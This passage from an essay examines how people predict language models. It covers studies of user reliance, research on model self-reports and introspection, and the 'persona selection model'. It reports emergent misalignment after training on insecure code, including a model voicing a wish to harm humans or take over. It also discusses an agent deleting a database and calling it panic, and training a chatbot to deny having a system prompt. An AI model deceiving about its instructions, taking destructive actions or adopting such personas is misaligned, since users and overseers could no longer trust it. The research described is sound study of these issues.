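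A more recent experiment found much less of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. They made one, three or five of the attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. But people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who saw it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

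Participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after easy errors, so the two studies don't completely contradict each other. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind that a tool is unlike a human if its failures are easy to learn, as with a calculator that is very good at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. This explanation seems plausible here, because the tool's errors followed the complexity of the diagrams and participants saw the attempts roughly in order of difficulty. ChatGPT's mathematical errors had no such pattern.

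### Generalising from one answer to another

Users often try a model on one task and then decide whether to trust it with another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of generalisation. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

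For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, does not change most people's view of its arithmetic. Some answers did change people's estimates, but did not always make them more accurate. After seeing a correct answer to a question about football players who swap positions during a match, participants became more confident that the model could answer a nearly identical question about another player, but Llama-2 70B got that question wrong. The same model computed an economic quantity correctly and failed a line of basic arithmetic.

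To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α says how much wrong answers matter. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. When α is 1, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569. When α is 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it came last, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, came first with 0.392. Their explanation is that people who see a very capable model succeed become too confident about its other answers.

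The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, though, and Vafa and colleagues computed it on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using a program trained to imitate people's estimates rather than the estimates themselves. The reversal is suggestive, but the individual failures are better evidence that people generalise badly, because real participants made them.

These failures may arise partly because people assume that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models' reliability as "local" and "opaque". A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one, so its average accuracy is a poor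 guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

People can also look for signs of reliability in the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models express doubt about answers to which the models assigned a low probability, participants' judgments became more accurate.

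Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and two of the three models got only 55 and 50 per cent right. Participants who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would have been too confident even if they misread nothing. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though.

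Most of these experiments used models now several generations old, so they don't show how large users' errors are today. They may still show how people predict what a model will do, since people may use the same methods with newer models.

### The human order of difficulty in 2026

In at least some conditions, newer models still do worse on tasks that people find easier. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same month. Anyone who imagined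 a person capable of Astra's FrontierMath score would have expected that person to do far better on ARC-AGI-3.

But Astra's score of 62.7 per cent depended on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that presents each environment to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text available to the model at each step. The example therefore does not hold with the second harness.

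This makes it a worse example of strange reasoning and perhaps a better one of input error. Someone playing a game remembers her earlier moves and their results. If she imagines playing as Astra, she will probably imagine remembering them too, but the model has only the text that the harness supplies. The higher score suggests that much of the trouble lay in that text. The second harness may also do some of the work that a player would do in her head, in which case the 99.9 per cent measures the model and the harness together. Either way, a good prediction requires knowing which harness is in use, which a person can't learn by imagining being Astra.

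### Human assumptions in research

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) argues that researchers also rely heavily on human comparisons. To measure how often abstracts describe models in human terms, Ibrahim and Cheng used a program that replaced words such as "the model" with a blank and estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". In computational linguistics, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence describing a model in human terms rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. For computer science papers about language models, the text reports a rise from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent during 2023 and 2024, but the graph of the same trend stops at 30 per cent, so the direction is more reliable than the figures.

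Ibrahim and Cheng's discussion of particular methods is better evidence of what researchers assume than researchers' vocabulary is, since "the model thinks" may only be shorthand. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user tells a model to work step by step, as a teacher might tell a pupil. This greatly helped with problems that take several steps, and someone who imagined being in the model's place could have predicted that. But it may not help models for the same reason it helps pupils. Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that examples made of random tokens can help as much as worked reasoning. They also cite work in which models reason by feeding internal vectors back into the network without turning them into words. Researchers may overlook this method if they assume that reasoning has to happen in sentences because their own mostly seems to.

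Testing models with human exams has had similar results. Exams gave researchers ready-made questions and a familiar standard, but exam designers were looking for the mistakes students make. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues instead started from the task of predicting the next token and asked what errors a system trained on it should make. They expected models to do worse when a task, or its correct answer, is rare in ordinary text, and found such failures even in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A student who can apply a rule doesn't usually fail because the answer is an unusual sentence, so putting oneself in the model's place would give no reason to look for these failures.

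Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers can still use human comparisons but should stop treating them as the default. They chose their cases to support this view, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often such comparisons mislead. The cases do show that a human comparison can lead researchers to a method that works, but for a different reason than the comparison implies.

### What simulation is to blame for

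The distinction between input and process error applies to these mistakes only if people made them by simulating. Some may instead have been applying a false theory of computers. The clearest case comes from *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, in which people tended to overestimate how well an AI would do relative to themselves. Someone who only imagined answering in the AI's place would expect it to do about as well as she would. To expect more, she would need another belief, such as that computers are good at this kind of task.

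The other mistakes are harder to classify. The table gives what seems the most natural reading of each, and a rival to it.

| Study | Mistake | Most natural reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Expecting GPT-4o to share one's own tastes | Input error: one's own preferences stay in the simulation | False theory that developers make models choose as people do |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Expecting ChatGPT to find hard what people find hard | Process error: the problem is the same but the way of solving it differs | False theory that some problems are simply harder for everyone |
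| Vafa and colleagues | Trusting a model with a question like one it got right | False theory that its skills come in human bundles | Process error: whoever can do the first would find the second easy |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Taking a long explanation as a sign of knowledge | False theory that length shows knowledge in a computer, as it often does in people | Input error: imagining the knowledge one would need to write so much |

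People may have used their own choices as a cue, as Tullis and Feder assume they do with trivia questions, so even the first row, which looks most like egocentric error, doesn't prove simulation.

A mistake also doesn't show that simulation is a worse method than the alternatives. Someone who knew only that ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems could predict an 82 per cent chance of success on every problem. If we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, her average squared error would be 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. Suppose a second person gets the average right but adjusts for human difficulty at the rate of 0.32 that Dreyfuss and Raux measured. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), her error is only slightly higher, at 0.148 + 0.32² × 0.2², or 0.152. A third person who ignored difficulty and predicted 60 per cent every time would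 have an error of 0.196. Projecting human difficulty onto the model could therefore do less harm than misjudging how good the model is overall, except where a user has to choose between a model and a person on problems that are much harder for one of them.

To show that simulation itself causes poor predictions, researchers would have to compare it with a method that doesn't use it. They could show two groups the same sample of a model's answers and ask both to predict its answers to new questions. One group would imagine answering each question in the model's place. The other would look only for patterns in the sample, such as which topics the model got wrong. A statistical program given the same sample could serve as another benchmark. Vafa and colleagues' program wouldn't be suitable because it predicts what people will believe about a model rather than what the model will answer.

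The researchers would also have to check that the first group really was simulating. They could give some of its members practice at the questions beforehand. If those people then expected the model to find the questions easier too, despite having learned nothing new about it, they were at least using themselves as a guide. Both groups should also predict other people's answers as well as the model's. If simulation fails because models differ from us, the group that imagines answering should lose its advantage, or fall behind, only when the target is a model. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to this design, since it tested predictions about both GPT-4o and people, but it let participants predict by any method they liked.

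## What a language model's statements about itself show

If Ruth expects Clara to retreat her bishop and Clara attacks instead, Ruth can ask her why. Clara might say that she had seen a checkmate Ruth had missed, or that defending bores her. The first answer would let Ruth correct an input error in her simulation, and the second a process error. Being able to ask is presumably part of why simulating other people works as well as it does.

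People also ask language models to explain themselves, and one answer Lemkin got was "I panicked instead of thinking." A model's statement about its own states, reasons or processes is a self-report. It can correct a user's picture of the model only if it depends on the state it describes, which an actor's scripted line does not. The mimicry argument gives a reason to doubt that self-reports depend on those states, but researchers can now partly check whether they do.

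### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers used the same method that had traced the model's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and found two paths of features, or recognisable patterns of activity, working in parallel.

One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a total of about 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Many people have memorised the same fact. The model combined the two results and wrote "95", the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

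When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it doesn't match either path.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance. This seems right, because text about addition often describes carrying and presumably almost never describes an estimate running alongside a calculation of the last digit. Pretraining therefore makes the model likely to answer "How did you get that?" by describing carrying, and the loss doesn't compare that answer with what the network did. A child's teacher, by contrast, shows her how to carry and how to describe it in the same lesson.

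The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a simulation of the model by asking it questions. A user who imagines adding 36 and 59 in the model's place will probably imagine carrying the 1. If the user then asks the model how it added the numbers, its answer will match. But the simulation and the answer both come from the way people do sums, so their agreement is no evidence that either describes what the model did.

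The tracing is incomplete, so the researchers could have missed some carrying, but that seems unlikely here because the paths they found are enough to produce 95. Other models may use other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helix rather like the hands of a clock.

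Some of a model's explanations match its computation. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the step it described, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. A reader couldn't easily tell from the text which explanation to believe.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

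*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This criterion does not require the model to be conscious or to have the direct access to its own states that people are often thought to have.

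Comșa and Shanahan apply their criterion to two examples. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Other parts could be loosely true, such as the choice to rhyme in couplets, since the rhyme in the first two lines did help to cause the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the description as a whole is best explained as an imitation of what human writers say, so it fails the criterion.

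In the second example, Gemini 1.0 Pro had to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the judgement through the sentence. They chose the examples to illustrate the idea and didn't measure how often such answers are right.

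The criterion separates the two cases sensibly, but the second shows how easy it is to meet. Anyone who read about quivering scents could have guessed that the temperature was high. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard with four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The state's influence must be internal, so it can't run through text the model has already written. The fourth condition, which Lindsey admits he has not tested directly, is that the model must register the state in some way before describing it. The report about temperature fails the third condition. It may still be useful to someone who wants to know the temperature, but he could have learned as much from the text about elephants.

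The second condition matters most for evidence. Suppose a model added two numbers by carrying, and said so when asked. Its report would be accurate, and the carrying would have led to the answer, 95, which in turn led to the explanation. But if the model would have said the same after using two parallel paths, its explanation would be no evidence of carrying. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that the state must cause the *content* of the report, which is what they seem to intend. Testing that requires changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too.

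### Models that predict themselves

In an early experiment, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts about it. One task was to predict the second character of the model's answer to a certain prompt. The team trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of such questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o.

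In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of what it would do matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. So it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

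Binder and colleagues suspect that the models were simulating themselves, by working out internally what they would write and then reporting its second character. If so, this is close to an ideal case of simulation, because f and g in the earlier notation are the same process and there is no process error. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they couldn't work out the whole story internally before answering.

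Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. Such predictions would be much more useful to users than predictions of the second letter of a reply.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself best without having any special access to its own states. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Like Hu and Frank, they looked both at a model's answers about which of two sentences, S₁ and S₂, was better English and at the probabilities it assigned to them. The difference Δ measures how strongly these probabilities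 favour the first sentence:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability of a sentence. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit its own Δ better than they fit the Δ of a near-identical model.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After accounting for how similar two models were, the researchers could learn nothing extra from a model's answers about that model in particular. They found the same when models chose between next words, even in strings of random words, where there was no right answer for different models to agree on. If Clara's account of how she chooses openings fitted her identical twin equally well, we would suspect she was describing what they had in common.

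The two studies are compatible because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. A negative result with models from 2024 also can't rule out introspection in later ones. But when a user asks a chatbot why it did something, the situation is probably closer to the study by Song and colleagues, unless the developers have trained the model to describe itself accurately.

### Concepts planted in the network

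Lindsey tested grounding more directly by changing the model's internal state. He recorded the model's activity when it was about to discuss a particular word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represented the concept. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

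At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Its "yes" is therefore much more informative than its "no". A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, so a successful report is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without. If half of all trials contained an injection, as in the follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), and the model answered "no" on the 80 per cent of injection trials where it did not succeed, a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

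The rest of what the model said deserves less trust. When the injected concept was "constellations", it reported Orion and the Big Dipper appearing "vividly" in its processing. Lindsey had verified only that it detected something and named the right concept, and he warns that such details may be invented. When the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

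The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to its activity while it was reading the sentence, it more often claimed that it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal activity, as well as the text, to judge whether it intended something. An agent that apologises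 for a deletion and calls it a mistake might be doing the same, but the experiment also shows that such a judgement can be wrong and come with an invented reason.

Later work has questioned how much these successes show. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Hahami and colleagues in which injections made models more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey had tested for this bias by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found none in Opus 4.1. The paper also cites Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying what it is about.

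In their own experiment, they tested how difficult the task is. They showed OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity during one, and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a probe, a very simple statistical classifier, to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activity. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
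|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did better than chance even when the network's parameters were random. A large disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads even through an untrained network, and reporting that trace may be quite easy for a model. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without having wider access to its own computation. The disturbance was also four times the size of the model's typical activity. When the researchers introduced it six layers later, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

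This is a good reason not to generalise, but it doesn't make the report less grounded. A person who says someone just stepped on her foot is also reporting something easy to detect. We believe her, but we wouldn't conclude that she could describe how her brain adds numbers.

### What a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which may help explain why models can report some states and not others. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a tiny change in the network's activity at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to write that token, next or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This identifies activity that generally makes the model more likely to write a word, even if it doesn't write it this time. When they told Claude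 Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the method detected "halfway" and "done" as it did so, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

Only a few such words are strongly active at any moment, and most of the network's processing happens outside them. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. We would expect a model to be able to report these states, since the method selects activity that leads to words. Its use of them in reasoning is more interesting. The two addition paths may belong to the processing it can't report, but this is a guess.

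In safety tests, the method found words such as "panic" that did not appear in the model's output. One could therefore look for "panic" in an agent's internal activity just before it deleted a database. Finding it would be better evidence that something related to panic was involved than a later apology would be. It wouldn't show that the agent felt panic, because the same word would presumably be active in a model summarising a thriller.

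The work has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic's report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

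### People also misreport their reasons

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people do not meet. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

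Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour by applying common beliefs about why anyone would do such a thing. A shopper who says she liked the knit, for example, is giving a reason that is usually a good one. As evidence, they compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' guesses, which were often much the same. Binder and colleagues made essentially the same comparison with Llama and GPT-4o.

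Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake people make. So making up reasons does not by itself set models apart from people. Anyone who dismisses an agent's explanation of why it deleted a database should also have some doubts when a colleague explains their own actions.

But the shopper's method works better for her than for the model. She relies on common beliefs about people, and because she is a person, they will often be true of her even if she has no insight into the particular case. The model also relies on beliefs about people, so it is right about itself only where it happens to work as they do. The similarity condition therefore applies to descriptions of oneself as well.

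Nisbett and Wilson's examples also concerned causes. The two researchers did not deny that people can usually say what they are looking at, what they are thinking about or whether something hurts. A model's reports of its current feelings, however, are among the hardest to support. The model Lindsey tested sometimes claimed emotional responses to an injection, which his experiment could not confirm. The closest equivalent to a person saying what is on her mind is a model naming an injected concept, and the model failed to do this about four times out of five.

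### Which self-reports to believe

A model's report about itself, such as "I don't know who that is", deserves more weight when researchers have found the internal states that produce it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and others, activated by familiar names, that switch these off. When the researchers artificially activated the second group, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, played chess. Its admissions of ignorance therefore depend on something like recognition. The mechanism sometimes fails without interference when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer.

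The table applies this to some common kinds of report.

| What the model says | Value as evidence | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who that is" | Fairly good, with known failures | Ask about real and invented people |
| "I would choose the first option" | Some, for short answers after suitable training | Give it the choice in fresh conversations |
| "I added the ones and carried the 1" | Little | Trace the computation, or study its mistakes |
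| "I panicked" | Little | Change the supposed cause and see whether the explanation changes |
| "I am sad" | Almost none | No accepted independent measure of whether it is true |

A model's mistakes can help test its explanation of how it adds, even without access to the network. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low. A model that finds the last digit correctly but estimates the size of the sum badly could as easily answer 105. Errors in both directions would count against the model's claim to carry the 1.

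An explanation like "I panicked" is particularly easy to test. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model given the history of another model's conversation will continue as if it had taken part. Lemkin could have given his agent's log, up to the deletion, to a different model and asked it why it had done that. If it gave the same explanation, the log alone would be enough to produce it. The original agent's answer would then give Lemkin no reason to think the agent had more information about the deletion than he could get by reading the log.

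## Simulating the character a model plays instead of the network

Even if a model's text has the wrong causes for users to simulate the network, perhaps they should instead imagine being the character whose words it writes. Another model that continues the conversation can take over that character, much as an understudy takes over a role. The network may be very unlike a person, but it learned its characters from text by and about people, so the characters should be human enough for us to simulate. Readers of novels already do this when they predict what Elizabeth Bennet will say to Mr Collins without knowing how Jane Austen's brain worked.

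This reply accepts the similarity condition, but applies it to the reader and the character instead of the reader and the network.

### Networks and characters

Andreas (2022) gave an early version of the idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that a model predicting the next word can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far, and use this to continue it. If a restaurant review opens with a complaint about the wait, for example, a model that represents the writer as annoyed will predict the rest better. Andreas was responding to critics, who had often concluded that a model trained only on documents could learn nothing about what their writers were trying to achieve. He claimed only that language models are models of intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense", and he acknowledged that the models of the time made many errors.

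Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), published under the pseudonym janus, separates the network from the characters more sharply. It calls the network a simulator and the things the network produces simulacra. The laws of physics govern both a scheming politician and a falling rock, but don't scheme themselves. Similarly, a network is a rule for extending text, and the same rule can produce characters with quite different aims, or text with no character in it.

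"Simulation" here means running a system forward step by step, as a weather forecaster does. It doesn't imply that the network works out a character's next words by anything like the off-line process Goldman describes. An actor in a period film may imagine being the character, but may also read about the period and plan how to play a difficult scene, and the network may likewise use other methods. The user can still simulate the character, whatever the network does.

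Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave a similar account in 2023, in which chatbots play roles. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model can answer consistently without having chosen an object. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers, and if the user reruns that last step, it may name a different one. Someone who imagines being the character will correctly expect consistent answers, but will wrongly expect the same object on every rerun. A model that writes out reasoning before it answers could keep to one object by writing it down at the start.

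### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues brought these ideas together in February 2026 under the name "persona selection model", without claiming to have originated them. A persona is a character that a network has learned to write. The Assistant is the persona that users of a chat system normally talk to, and they distinguish it from the network that writes its words. In one of their examples, a network that has only been pretrained completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

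Their formal statement has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a network a probability distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example makes the personas that would have given that response more probable, and the others less.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the Assistant appears.
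4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determiner of how the whole system behaves. To predict the system, one should ask what the Assistant would do, according to what the trained network has learned about it.

These claims leave room for other influences, since a key determiner need not be the only one. Post-training can also teach abilities that no earlier character had, such as calling other software in the format Claude uses. The Assistant can vary between conversations, and a user who fills a prompt with examples of it obeying harmful requests can make it more likely to obey the next one. The network may also play the character badly or drop it. Some chatbots that were asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text that resembled their training data.

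Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning, meaning reasoning about the Assistant as one would about a person, to predict what the Assistant will do and how training will change it. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably also not want its developers to retrain it to answer them. To predict the effect of training, a developer considering whether to reward a response should ask what sort of person would give it.

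Only the first of these clearly calls for simulation. Asking what the Assistant would do is like Gordon's example of imagining being Mr Tees, in which one takes on another person's character before deciding what to do. To say what sort of person would give a certain response, one needs to know which traits tend to go together, which is the kind of general knowledge that theory-theorists describe. Someone could know a lot about this without ever imagining being that person. So even if the persona selection model is right, much of its success may support folk psychology rather than simulation.

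### Training on insecure code

The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising effects of training. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In one training example, a user asks for help filling in a missing line of a medical app that accepts patients' insurance details. The response supplies a command that is dangerous to use on data from strangers, and gives no warning. After this training, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the examples mentioned neither.

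Asking what sort of person would write such code makes the result less strange. She might be careless, but she might also be malicious, and malicious people do other harmful things. The second part of the formal statement can be written as

P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) P(c) / Σ P(y | x, c′) P(c′),

where c is a character, x is the request, y is the response, and the sum runs over all the characters c′. The figures in the table are invented.

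| Character | Before training | Chance of writing the insecure line unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about it, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the example would barely change the probability that each one was writing. Two 2025 studies, one by Wichers and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues, tested essentially this. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model misbehave more widely. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act rather than to bully.

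The code was the same in both cases and only the request differed, so an explanation that mentioned only the code would not predict the difference in results.

This calculation is too simple. It would make malice practically certain after ten examples, but one of the post's three authors remarks in the discussion below it that broadly malicious behaviour is still rare in these models. The table may leave out the character who fits best, someone who sabotages code but is otherwise normal. Training may also not work quite like updating probabilities, and Marks and colleagues themselves think the view that it does nothing else is somewhat too strong.

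In the same discussion, a reader objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as well. The reader's point was that most people who write insecure code are badly taught, not malicious, so if the language model had stayed harmless, defenders of the theory could have said it had learned to play a poor programmer. Marks and colleagues replied that malice only has to become more likely than before. This can happen even if carelessness remains the more likely explanation, as it does after one example in the table. They added that the training code looks much worse than ordinary bad code. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason.

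The reply also concedes that a harmless model would not have been strong evidence against the persona selection model. This is consistent with counting the surprising result as strong evidence for it. Suppose the result had a 30 per cent chance under the persona selection model and a 1 per cent chance under its rivals. Seeing the result would then favour the persona selection model by 30 to 1, while not seeing it would favour the rivals by only 99 to 70. The reader is still right that it is easy to overestimate such chances after the event, and that predictions made beforehand would be more convincing.

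Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain away. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38, for example. It is hard to think of anyone today who would do both, but someone writing in the 1880s might well have.

In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This fits the persona selection model. Ruth would not start speaking German because she had read a hundred articles saying that she spoke it. An actor who read the same thing about her character might, if she knew German. The result supports treating the Assistant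 as a part that the network plays. It also shows that users can go wrong if they imagine being the Assistant and assume it has a fixed character of its own.

### A prediction made in advance

Asking what sort of person would give an answer can also lead to predictions about experiments nobody has done yet. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep the system prompt secret. It could train the chatbot to reply "I do not have a system prompt", which is false, or "I'm sorry, I cannot disclose the contents of my system prompt". Both replies keep the secret, so a developer who thinks only about whether the chatbot follows the rule has no reason to expect them to differ in any other way.

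But a person who gave the first reply would be lying, and someone who lies about her instructions is more likely to lie about other things. The persona selection model therefore predicts that training on the first reply will make the chatbot somewhat less honest elsewhere. For instance, it might more often claim to have tested code it never ran. Training on the second reply should not have this effect, because honest people also keep secrets.

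To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on each reply, and then count the false claims each copy makes in tasks unrelated to system prompts. If the copies were equally honest, that would count against the persona selection model, though not decisively, because a few examples of one lie might have too little effect to measure.

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to emotions. If a developer trains a warm and friendly chatbot to deny having feelings, the network may come to represent the Assistant as someone who hides her feelings, as we would often suspect of a person who behaved that way.

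### Features shared with fictional people

Researchers at Anthropic have also found evidence inside networks, where the Assistant and characters in stories share several features. If post-training had built the Assistant from nothing, there might have been little overlap. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict is active both when the model is given an ethical dilemma and when the text describes a character facing one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for panic is active both when someone threatens to shut the model down and when the text describes people panicking.

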